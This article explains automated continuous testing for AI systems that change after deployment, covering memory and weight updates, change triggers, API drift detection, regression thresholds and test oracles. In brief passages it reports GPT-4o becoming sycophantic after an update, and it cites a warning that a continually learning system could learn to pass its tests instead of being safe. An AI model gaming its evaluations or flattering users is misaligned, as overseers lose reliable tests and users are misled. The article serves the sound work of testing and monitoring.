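# Automated continuous testing of AI systems that change faster than people can re-test them

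## What does it mean for an AI system to change faster than people can re-test it?

In automated continuous testing, machines test an AI system whenever it changes, without a person having to request the test. Programmers have tested ordinary software this way for decades. For AI systems, it matters most when the system changes many times between rounds of human testing. A test result applies to the version tested, and users may have a different version by the time the result arrives.

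An AI system consists of a model, such as the language model behind ChatGPT or Claude, and a harness. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory handling and code that turn the model into a working product or an agent, which is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions. An update is any change to a deployed system, whether to the harness or to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Developers check a version by running a test suite, a set of cases, against it. A regression occurs when a system loses, wholly or partly, a property it had before an update. For example, an assistant has regressed if it used to refuse to write malware and now sometimes agrees. A gate is a rule that lets an update go live only if its test result meets stated conditions.

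### Two life cycles

For most language models, developers train the model, fix its weights, evaluate the fixed version and deploy it. Some months later they do the same with a successor. Conversations with the deployed model do not change its weights. The news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn* that praising a model during a chat has no effect on its weights, and that what Claude seems to remember about a user is stored in a separate database.

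Developers have several reasons to freeze a model after release. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to get worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. Another is trust. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," says the engineer Gabe Goodhart in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. A third is certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning after release, identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of such learning, rather than computing time. A released model gathers a benchmark report, integration tests, a review by people who deliberately attack it to find faults, and increasingly an outside sign-off. Each of these refers to one exact set of weights, so none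 of them covers the model once its weights change.

A continually changing system is never frozen. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, formally describes how this differs from a frozen system. It uses *z* for the system's internal state, which includes its weights, its memories and the conversation so far, and *x* for a user's input. The system draws its output from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* keeps the value it had at release, so the distribution depends only on *x*, and a test on Monday is informative about Tuesday. If the system keeps changing, *z* can be different by Tuesday and can differ between users, so the same question can produce a different distribution of outputs.

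### How an evaluation expires

Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) examines how safety testing is affected when models keep learning after release. A government institute evaluates a developer's model, M, and writes a report, and the developer then releases M. The report is useful because people use the same model that the institute tested. If M learns in use, it becomes M′, then M″, and the report describes a version that no longer exists.

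Barez illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss exploits with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploits than it was when evaluators tested it. Other users push back when it refuses their requests. Many of them have a legitimate purpose, so CodeBot, which learns from user satisfaction, learns to refuse less often. Two of its test results are now out of date, even though nobody has attacked it.

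CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it shows how the loss could happen, not how often it does. There is some evidence that the mechanism is real. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, point out that safety behaviour in current models already erodes within a single long conversation. Experimenters have also measured losses of safety in self-evolving agents, which change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow from experience. Barez's suggested remedies include a limit on drift, the accumulated difference in behaviour between the running system and the approved version (the last one that passed a full review). A system that exceeded the limit would be re-tested automatically.

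Barez's argument could also cover memory. He sets it aside because an operator can delete a harmful document from a database, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. He is right that memory is easier to repair, but a change to either can put a test report out of date. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent whose weights stayed fixed while it stored short lessons from feedback and looked them up later. On simulated banking tasks, with corrections as the feedback, the stronger of two models went from succeeding in 24.8% of single attempts to 39.7%. The set-up favours memory, since the agent met each task four times and could use its notes from earlier attempts. Still, testing only the weights would have missed the improvement, and a memory that can raise a success rate that much can presumably lower it too.

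### What can change

So the list of things to watch is longer than the weights. One plain example for each:

- Weights: a company retrains its coding model on whether users kept the code it suggested.
- Memory: a support agent notes that a customer prefers refunds to vouchers, and acts on the note next time.
- Tools: an operator connects a calendar assistant to e-mail, and an assistant that could only draft messages can now send them.
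- Workflow: an agent that used to have a second model check its answers drops the check because it is slow.
- Prompts and settings: someone adds "keep answers short" to the standing instructions, and the warnings disappear from answers about medicines.
- A supplier's model behind an unchanged name: a firm calls a model by a general name such as "latest", the supplier points that name at a newer version overnight, and not a line of the firm's own code has changed.

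### What changes often today, and what is still research

Memory is the part of an AI system that most often changes by itself. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a background process called "dreaming", which ChatGPT uses to curate its memories from past chats. Thurrott (2026) reported a newer version in June 2026 that updates memories automatically. Anthropic added a feature of the same name to its Managed Agents in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process that reviews an agent's earlier sessions and reorganises its memory. The operator can review the changes before they take effect or let them through automatically, in which case the agent may run with a memory that no person has read.

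People change prompts, tools and settings by hand, often in response to a complaint. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes a routine in which someone patches the prompt, closes the ticket and later sees the same kind of mistake again. Suppliers also release new models often. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a small site that takes its dates from the vendors' announcements, counts eight releases from four vendors between 9 and 18 November. A customer can often stay on an older version until the supplier retires it. Barez remarks that there is little transparency about how often suppliers quietly change a model while keeping its name.

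Whether model weights change this quickly is disputed. Barez thought in January that continual learning at scale was "pretty far" off for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. S&P Global (2026) said in February that most deployed generative systems do not update their weights in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify changes to weights, and changes an agent makes to its own architecture, as subjects of active research.

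At least one commercial system was already an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on its users' behaviour and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs the result through its test suites. If the suites show no significant regression, the new version goes live. Unlike CodeBot, each version stays fixed while people use it and must pass tests before release, so the process is closer to the frozen life cycle repeated up to four times a day. Even so, Cursor could release nine new versions during a two-day round of human testing.

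By November 2026, others were selling the same idea. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets customers connect an open model to their applications and retrain it automatically on feedback from real work. The legal AI company Harvey is a client. Trajectory's founders say that people stay in control of the training.

Two laboratory methods reported in late 2026 have a model change its own weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes an offline phase in which a model moves what it has recently picked up into its long-term weights. Google publicised the method in October, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that the experiments used open models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, that Google said nothing about deployment, and that nobody outside the team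 has replicated the results. In a November preprint, an open model edited its own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) puts the best gain at 6.6 percentage points on unseen maths problems. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build up, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

Barez's estimate looks right so far for large general-purpose models, and none of these reports shows one learning into its weights from live conversations. That is little reassurance, because specialised models already change their weights several times a day, and memory changes in products that a great many people use. Products use memory partly because testing weight updates is burdensome. *Learning on the Job* lists the new evaluation and safety cycle that every weight update requires among the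 costs that make such updates prohibitive for many organisations, and offers memory as an alternative. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for controlling deployed language models, would deliberately put fast learning in memory, where operators can correct or delete an item, and keep weight updates rare and subject to regression tests. This is a sensible way to keep changes reversible, but memory would then change fastest and need tests of its own.

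### Three times

Whether testing keeps up depends on the interval between updates, the duration of a test, and the time until a fault does harm.

A hypothetical agent pays suppliers' invoices and rewrites its memory every 10 minutes. A round of human testing takes 2 days, so the agent goes through 288 versions before the testers report. An automated suite takes 3 hours, which reduces the lag to 18 versions, but its result still describes a version the agent has already replaced. If the suite runs around the clock, it tests 8 of the day's 144 versions. Eighteen copies of the suite, with one starting every 10 minutes, would test them all, but each result would still come 3 hours late.

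These are counts of versions, not faults, and most rewrites probably change nothing that matters. But the calculation assumes a single shared memory. If each of 1,000 customers had a separate one, there would be 144,000 versions a day. This is why Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testing after every learning step is ideal but infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately to each user.

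Suppose the 9:00 rewrite leaves the agent with a false note that lists a fraudster's bank account as a regular supplier's. The next payment goes out at 9:30. Even if the suite tests exactly this version and finds the fault, it reports at noon, when the money is gone. The two-day human round would have been quick enough if the agent had instead been filing invoices under the wrong heading, which does no harm until the accounts close at the end of the quarter. A test is therefore useful only if it reports before the harm occurs, whether it covers every version or lags many versions behind.

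A gate changes this by holding each update until it passes the tests. *SoftModel* (2026) describes a design for a model that keeps learning while in service. A working copy learns freely, a committed version answers users, and only updates that pass the gate move from the working copy to the committed version. Such a gate keeps the false note from affecting any payment, provided that the suite catches it. But testing also delays every update. With one suite running around the clock, the invoice agent can adopt at most 8 new memories a day, and it always works from a memory that is between 3 and 6 hours old. That delay may be too long for an agent whose value lies in knowing what happened ten minutes ago.

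### What ordinary software testing takes for granted

Automated continuous testing comes from continuous integration, in which programmers merge small changes into a shared body of code, often many times a day, and every change starts a suite of automated tests. If a test fails, the change is held until someone fixes it. A typical test gives a function the numbers 2 and 3 and checks that it returns 5. This requires repeatable output and a known right answer, and AI systems often provide neither. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can pass a test and then fail it minutes later without any update to the model. One failure therefore doesn't prove that an update made the model worse. Nor can anyone write down the single correct reply to a customer's complaint, since many replies would be acceptable and others would be wrong in ways that nobody thought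 to list. Correct answers can also go out of date, for example when a tax rate changes. O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a chapter from a handbook on machine learning systems, warns that a fixed test set is not enough for a model that retrains to follow a changing world.

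## Which changes should start a test, and how are they noticed?

An AI system can change without a programmer merging any code, so its operators need triggers other than code merges. A trigger is an event or measurement that starts a test run without a person asking for one. The usual triggers are recorded changes, counts and timers, measured shifts in behaviour, and user reports, each of which misses some changes that another would catch.

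### Recorded changes

A program can detect changes by computing a hash of each part of the system, including the model's weights, the prompt, the tool list and the document store. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and altering one character of the file gives a different string. The program starts the test suite if any hash differs from the one recorded for the last tested version.

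Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, works out a similar scheme, illustrated with an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. The test suite is frozen: its cases stay the same from run to run, so a different result points to the system and not to the test. The cases come from the main workflows and from failures that have already happened. One might ask for a visit window, the range of days in which a study participant must return, and check that the right numbers appear. Others ask for a diagnosis, which the assistant must refuse, or try to extract made-up patient identifiers planted in its documents. Three changes start the suite automatically:

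- a new model version or supplier;
- a change to the prompt templates or to the algorithm that ranks retrieved documents;
- a major update to the document collection.

The wording of answers can vary, but the test suite checks them against an earlier baseline for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaked identifiers and greater bias. Zhou also scales the testing to the change. A new supplier might require the full suite and an attack by testers, while a small prompt edit might require only part of the suite.

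The design is sensible, but it depends on the list. Zhou's list omits tools and memory, which would be a serious gap for an agent. Zhou also doesn't define "major" or give thresholds, even though a single wrong page is enough to produce a wrong visit window. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations.

It also matters which copy of the prompt the program hashes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three times in 2025 when altered system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation) reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. xAI blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once. A hash of the prompt in use would have changed each time, but a hash of the approved file in xAI's repository might not have if someone had edited the live prompt directly.

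A fault in the infrastructure that runs a model can make its answers worse without changing any files, so a hash of the weights may stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

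### Counts and clocks

An operator can also run the suite after every *N* memory writes, or every night. Neither rule requires anyone to know what changed, so both can catch changes that nobody thought to record.

The invoice agent from the previous section rewrites its memory 144 times a day. Testing after every 20 rewrites means about 7 runs a day, which is close to the limit for one suite. But if the fraudster's account number enters the memory with the first of those 20, the agent uses it for more than three hours before the test begins. Counting rewrites treats harmless and dangerous ones alike. Testing on a schedule can miss a change entirely, since a nightly test will never find a bad prompt that went live at 10:00 and was removed at 16:00.

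Both also cost money when the system has not changed. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five language models four times a day, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Measured shifts

The third option is to watch live traffic and start a test when a statistic leaves its usual range. Zhou suggests tracking refusal rates and the mix of questions, among other signals. A shift in the questions matters even if the system is unchanged. Once staff start asking the clinical assistant about billing, a test suite written for study procedures covers much less of what the assistant does.

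Averages can hide changes in behaviour, though. If an update makes an assistant refuse more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones, its overall refusal rate may stay at 4%, and no test starts. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 also barely moves any average. Averages can cause false alarms too. An accountancy firm's assistant would trigger one every spring, when clients file their taxes and the requests change, even if the assistant itself had not.

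### Reports from users

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable, although its name had stayed the same. OpenAI traced the change to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days (Ristea and Mavroudis, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026).

Users can find faults that nobody had written a test for, but only after they have been exposed to them, and they mostly report what annoys them. People who got their way by pushing back against CodeBot's refusals would have little reason to complain that it now refuses less. Large numbers of users don't guarantee a quick report either, as the weeks of undetected faults at Anthropic show.

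### Changes that a supplier does not announce

A customer who rents a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to it over the internet, cannot hash its weights to check for changes. The supplier's labels may offer another way to notice them. OpenAI has attached a "system fingerprint" to answers from one of its APIs. This code identifies the configuration that produced the answer, and the usual advice to developers was to treat a new code as a sign of change.

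In spring 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one unchanging prompt to six OpenAI model names, with fixed settings, and collected 69,600 codes over two months. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. This was true even of dated names, which are supposed to refer to one fixed version. Tests set to start whenever the code changes would therefore run almost constantly.

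Most of those firings would probably be pointless. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints (addresses at which a supplier serves a model) in 2025 and flagged no changes in behaviour. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that the code often changes without any change that matters to the customer.

So customers have to test behaviour by sending the same probe prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did an early version of this in 2023, running several benchmarks on ChatGPT. Their study is mainly of historical interest here because it took thousands of queries and compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. Unannounced changes are harder to detect because the answers vary at random even when the model hasn't changed.

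Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples. The customer takes about 25 prompts and collects an average of 10 answers to each from a reference, such as last month's API or a model's published weights. The customer then collects as many from today's API. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. From this the test computes a distance:

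distance = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If both samples come from the same model, answers from different samples are as similar as answers from the same sample, and the distance is close to zero. A program can estimate how large a distance chance alone can produce by shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and recomputing the distance each time.

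The test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, with false alarms held to 5%, across models the team had watermarked or quantised (stored at lower numerical precision to make them cheaper to run). It detected the mildest quantisation much less often. In the summer of 2024, the team checked 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

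An endpoint can change without getting worse. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. An alarm is therefore a reason to run the test suite, which has to establish whether there is a regression. The absence of an alarm also proves little. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to three resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify that the reseller serves the real model.

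Hourly monitoring needs a cheaper test. A language model gives every candidate for the next token a probability, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and compare average log-probabilities over a few repetitions. An update to the weights usually shifts these numbers slightly, even if the model still picks the same token. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log-probabilities.

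Their later method, B3IT, needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which the top two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. The customer sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. Most prompts then produce the same token every time, even after a small change to the weights. On the prompts B3IT uses, tiny numerical differences between runs make the output alternate between the two tokens. A small change to the weights makes one token clearly more likely, and the other stops appearing. To find such prompts, Chauvin and colleagues send many short random prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. This worked on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

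The table gives each method's results on a benchmark of small open models with deliberate alterations, some as slight as a single step of further training. AUC is the probability that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it compares | Cost of hourly checks for a year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions from a standard benchmark | Share of correct answers | $332 | 0.878 |
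| Model Equality Testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens | $146 | 0.670 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| B3IT | The text of one token | $2.20 | 0.9 |

B3IT's figures come from a later, extended version of the benchmark, on which a zero-temperature variant of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The researchers who built the benchmark also invented the two cheap methods, so independent results would be useful. Still, a cost difference this large is unlikely to be an artefact, and the cheap methods make constant monitoring affordable for almost anyone.

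Outside the laboratory, it is hard to know how many alarms are real. Log-probability tracking covered 189 endpoints for more than four months and produced 37 suspected changes. When the team asked suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two never replied and two refused to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. B3IT found 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed that in one of these, the supplier Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

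Answers also vary for legitimate reasons, because honest suppliers choose different temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these differences while looking for suppliers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. It scores how unlikely each answer would be from the advertised model, corrects for any shift across the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look unusual.

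With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in API charges, *API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. It detected the replacement of 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never detected it in one of the others. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, detected none of the 10% replacements in the preprint's comparison of the two methods. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which changes the test is set to tolerate. *API-TAIL* also needs the advertised model's weights, so customers of closed models can't use it.

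A dishonest supplier can also answer recognisable probes with the old model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) combines the evidence so that a few revealing probes can outweigh many uninformative ones, which helps if the supplier recognises only some of them. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no such method can work against a supplier that has tuned its model to match on all the probes. They describe an alternative in which secure hardware signs each answer together with a statement of the exact configuration that produced it. Any update would change the statement, so customers would have a record of the change to act on. But the supplier has to cooperate, and the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale does not yet exist.

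### The previous version or the approved version?

All these comparisons need a reference. In their live monitoring of log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues compared each run of 24 hourly readings with the 24 before it. This works well for a sudden swap, but would probably miss a slow drift, because the model would change little from one day to the next.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 probe prompts, compares every update with the previous version, and raises an alarm if more than 2% of the answers change. Each update changes 0.5%, or 5 answers, so the alarm never sounds. After 40 updates, up to 200 answers, or 20%, may differ from those of the approved version if every update changed different ones. If the changes fell at random, about 18% would have changed at least once, and some of those might have changed back. Either way, the drift is many times the threshold. At Cursor's fastest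 pace, 40 updates take a little over eight days, while the invoice agent goes through 40 rewrites in less than seven hours.

Comparing each update with the approved version would set off the alarm at about the fifth update, when the difference reaches 2.5%. But it would also flag changes the operator wanted. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, every correct answer about refunds will then differ from the approved version. Enough changes like this would keep the alarm on permanently, and people would stop looking at it.

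Operators can reduce this problem by separating probes whose answers may change from those whose answers should not. For example, answers about refunds may change when the policy does, but the system should still refuse to write malware after every update. It also helps to compare each new version with both the approved version and the previous one. The first comparison measures the total drift, and the second shows how much each update contributed. The reference should move only after another full review. If a program reset it whenever an update passed, the "approved" version would just be the previous version, and the 2% allowance would start afresh every time.

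### Where to set the threshold

A check with a 5% false-alarm rate, run hourly, raises about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues counted only 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so a customer using such a check would investigate hundreds of false alarms for each real change. Their own live rule was far stricter, requiring a reading at least 12 standard deviations above its running average, as well as a minimum size. This filters out noise, but it must also miss some small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory. For B3IT, the team counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which filters out brief disturbances but delays every alarm by four days.

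When every interaction changes the system, it is also unclear which versions to compare. Barez, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asks whether a model is a new version after a million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary. He proposes a limit on drift, which doesn't depend on counting versions, but admits that nobody has fully developed such a limit.

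*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with an adjustable tolerance for change. The approved model and the current one answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates every answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The test starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the two sets of scores differ. It divides the return on each pair of answers by *e*^ε, where ε is the tolerance, so the stake tends to grow only if the difference exceeds what the operator permits. If the difference is within the tolerance, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The operator can therefore stop and raise the alarm as soon as the stake reaches 20.

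The team tried the test with zero tolerance on three open models whose safety training they had removed by further training. It detected nearly 80% of even the least altered versions, typically using hundreds of prompts, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. But hundreds of prompts may be too many for an agent that changes every ten minutes. The 5% applies to each test, so separately testing each of the invoice agent's 144 daily versions could produce about 7 false alarms a day.

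Statistical methods cannot determine how much change is acceptable. An operator can find the lower limit by comparing repeated runs of the approved version, since a threshold below that level of noise would be useless. Above that limit, the tolerance should depend on how much harm a change could cause. It can be generous for changes in an assistant's tone but should be close to zero for changes in how it handles payments to unfamiliar accounts.

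How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. If it takes the system offline, the threshold has to be high. If it only starts the test suite, a false alarm wastes one run, while a miss could let a fraudulent payment through, so the operator should set the threshold as low as the budget allows. The invoice agent's suite takes 3 hours, so that means about 8 alarms a day. For their method, Chauvin and colleagues likewise recommend running a cheap, sensitive check all the time and investigating thoroughly when it fires.

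A system that learns from every interaction also learns from the probes used to test it. Barez warns that under constant evaluation, such a system could learn to pass the tests instead of learning to be safe. The probes should therefore go to a copy of the system with learning switched off.

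## How does an automated test decide whether a changed system passes?

Once a trigger has started the test suite, a test oracle decides whether each output is acceptable. Many requests to an AI system have no single correct answer, so an oracle is hard to specify in advance, which is known as the oracle problem. Updates make the problem worse because a system that is meant to adapt should change some of its answers.

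In the earlier example, a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and an employee updates the instructions of the assistant that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. The next day the assistant gives customers 14 days, tells one of them that the shop doesn't deliver to Ireland, and is rather curt. The first change is the purpose of the update. The second is a regression if the shop still delivers to Ireland, but correct if it stopped last week. The third may not bother anyone. A program that only compares the new answers with the old ones finds three differences and cannot rank them. To tell adaptation from regression, it needs information from outside the system about the shop's current policies and the behaviour the shop wants to keep. Oracles differ mainly in how they get that information.

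### Fixed rules

The simplest oracle is a rule that a program can check, such as "never issue a refund above $200 without a person's approval". The test asks for a $350 refund in twenty different ways and checks the payment commands that the assistant sends, ignoring the wording of its replies. This kind of rule is an invariant, which should hold before and after every update, so wanted changes to the system rarely conflict with it. If the shop raises the refund limit, someone only needs to change one number in the rule.

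Rules work less well on text. When an assistant should decline a request, such as one for a diagnosis, Zhou suggests checking that the answer contains a refusal phrase and no forbidden keywords. But "I can't give medical advice, though that sounds like shingles" passes unless "shingles" is on the keyword list. Zhou therefore rates the potential for automation as high for checking refusal phrases and keywords but only medium for subtler content.

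The suite also needs to test whether the system is still useful. An assistant that refuses every refund after an update would never break the $200 rule, so one case should require a legitimate $40 refund to go through.

### Reference answers

For some questions, a person can write down the right answer in advance and a program can compare the output with it. In Zhou's version, experts list the facts that a good answer to each question must include, and the program checks for those facts and for contradictions. The shop's test might look for "14 days", but a search for that phrase alone would also accept "we used to give 14 days, but now it's 30", so the test needs to check for contradictions too.

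Even when an answer is a single number, the test program has to find it in the model's output. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models on maths and programming, among other tasks. For the harder maths problems, their program took the last boxed expression as the answer, or the last number if there was no box. They excluded any answer that hit the length limit, because the program would have marked it wrong even if the reasoning was on course for the right answer. Without that precaution, an update that lengthens a model's answers could look like a loss of mathematical ability. For programming tasks, they ran the model's code against unit tests. Unit tests accept any program that produces the right results, which avoids much of the oracle problem, but few tasks outside programming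 can be checked this way.

The main weakness of reference answers in a system that keeps changing is that they go out of date. When the refund policy changes, someone has to update the answer key from the policy itself. If a program instead fills in the key from the updated system's outputs, all the tests pass, but any regression becomes the new standard.

### Metamorphic relations

Testers sometimes don't know the right answer but do know how two answers should relate. A rule describing that relationship is called a metamorphic relation. For example, "How long do I have to send this back?" and "What's your returns window?" should get equivalent answers. This check needs no answer key, so it still works after the policy change, when both answers should change from 30 days to 14. If only one changes, the update has reached only part of the system, perhaps because one wording still retrieves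 an old note from the assistant's memory.

Zhou uses the same idea to look for bias. The test describes two patients who differ only in age, gender or ethnicity, and compares the answers for tone, content and completeness.

An assistant that is consistently wrong passes every test of this kind. The expected relation between answers may also be false in some cases, since a patient's age can be a good reason for different advice. A person or a program must still decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent, which brings back part of the original problem.

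### Comparison with an earlier version

Testers can also run the old and new versions on the same cases. The usual summary is the change in accuracy, which can hide a lot. Suppose a suite has 100 cases, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

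An update that fixes seven cases and breaks five will pass a gate that only requires accuracy not to fall. The customers affected by the five new failures are still worse off, because the seven fixes help other people. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip.

The idea of a negative flip, a case the old system got right and the new one gets wrong, comes from image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, give the example of an improved photo organiser that mislabels pictures the old one had labelled correctly. They trained the same image classifier twice, changing only the random starting weights. Each copy was right on 78.3% of the test images, but the two differed on 10.4% of them, which by the researchers' estimate means about 5.2% negative flips with no change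 in accuracy. They also trained a new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images the old one had got right, which cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same pattern in language tasks. One task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Moving from a smaller to a larger version of the language model BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of cases went from right to wrong, about eight times the gain. When the smaller model was retrained with only a different random seed, 2.32% of cases went from right to wrong.

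Published flip rates are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. Yan and Xie divide by all cases, which gives 5% in the example above. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides by the new version's errors to get the "negative flip impact". In the example this is 5 out of 8, so the update introduced 62.5% of the new version's mistakes.

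On hard questions, recent language models often switch between right and wrong answers from one version to the next. Sheng and Lu compared Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) with its successor Qwen3 (8 billion) on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 got 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong (29.3% of them, or about 12% of all the questions). The rise in accuracy implies that roughly 430 other answers went from wrong to right. On school maths problems, most of which both models solved, Qwen3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had solved. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so larger models that do reason may well switch less often.

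Some of those flips are probably due to chance. A model that gives two options nearly equal probability can switch between them after a tiny change that makes it no worse in general. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tried to separate real changes from noise with a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 answered each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. For every question, Cacioli divided the change in the success rate by the error expected from repeated runs, and counted the change as real if the result exceeded 1.96. In practice, at least two of the ten answers had to change.

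Accuracy rose by 1.6 points. By this measure, 11.0% of the questions had improved and 10.3% had got worse. Losses outnumbered gains in physics, while the reverse was true in law, economics and psychology. Comparing single answers was a poor substitute. Of the 329 questions it flagged as changed, 25% had not reliably changed, and it missed 42% of the 425 that had. The single answers were generated at a different temperature from the repeated ones, which may explain some of the disagreement. For a second pair of models, no more questions got worse than shuffling the version labels could produce. So a single changed answer is a reason to run the case again, and the number of repeats depends on how sure the operator needs to be.

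Flips can also separate adaptation from regression if the answer key is current. Suppose the shop changes its key to 14 days before it runs the comparison. The old version's answer of 30 days is now wrong, so a new version that answers 14 days produces a positive flip. If the new version still answers 30 days, both versions are wrong, which shows that the update did not work. The false claim about Ireland is a negative flip. With last month's key, the same program would count the wanted change as a regression.

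Flips are hard to find without an answer key. Sheng and Lu tested whether signals such as the new model's confidence could predict them. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence predicted flips well among questions the old model had answered correctly (AUC 0.82 to 0.85). But without a key, nobody knows which old answers were correct, and on the full set of questions the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above guessing. In three trials, they sent the riskiest-looking 10% of cases back to the old model, and accuracy clearly improved in only one.

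A gate that allowed no negative flips would block almost every new model, because even retraining with a different random seed produces some. As with drift, the allowance should depend on the possible harm. It should be zero for payments, counting only flips that a repeat test confirms, and perhaps 2% for small talk.

### Graders

None of these oracles can judge whether the assistant has become too curt. For such questions, most automated suites use a grader, an AI model that reads the output and scores it against written instructions. A grader can handle open-ended answers and unexpected wording, but it is also an AI system that makes errors and can change.

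Before relying on a grader, a team has to calibrate it against people's judgments. People label a sample of outputs, the grader scores the same sample, and the team adjusts the grader's instructions or pass mark until its results match people's labels well enough on a fresh sample. Overall agreement can be misleading. If people find 950 of 1,000 answers acceptable, a grader that approves everything matches their labels 95% of the time but catches none of the 50 bad answers. The team should look separately at the bad answers the grader approved and the good ones it rejected.

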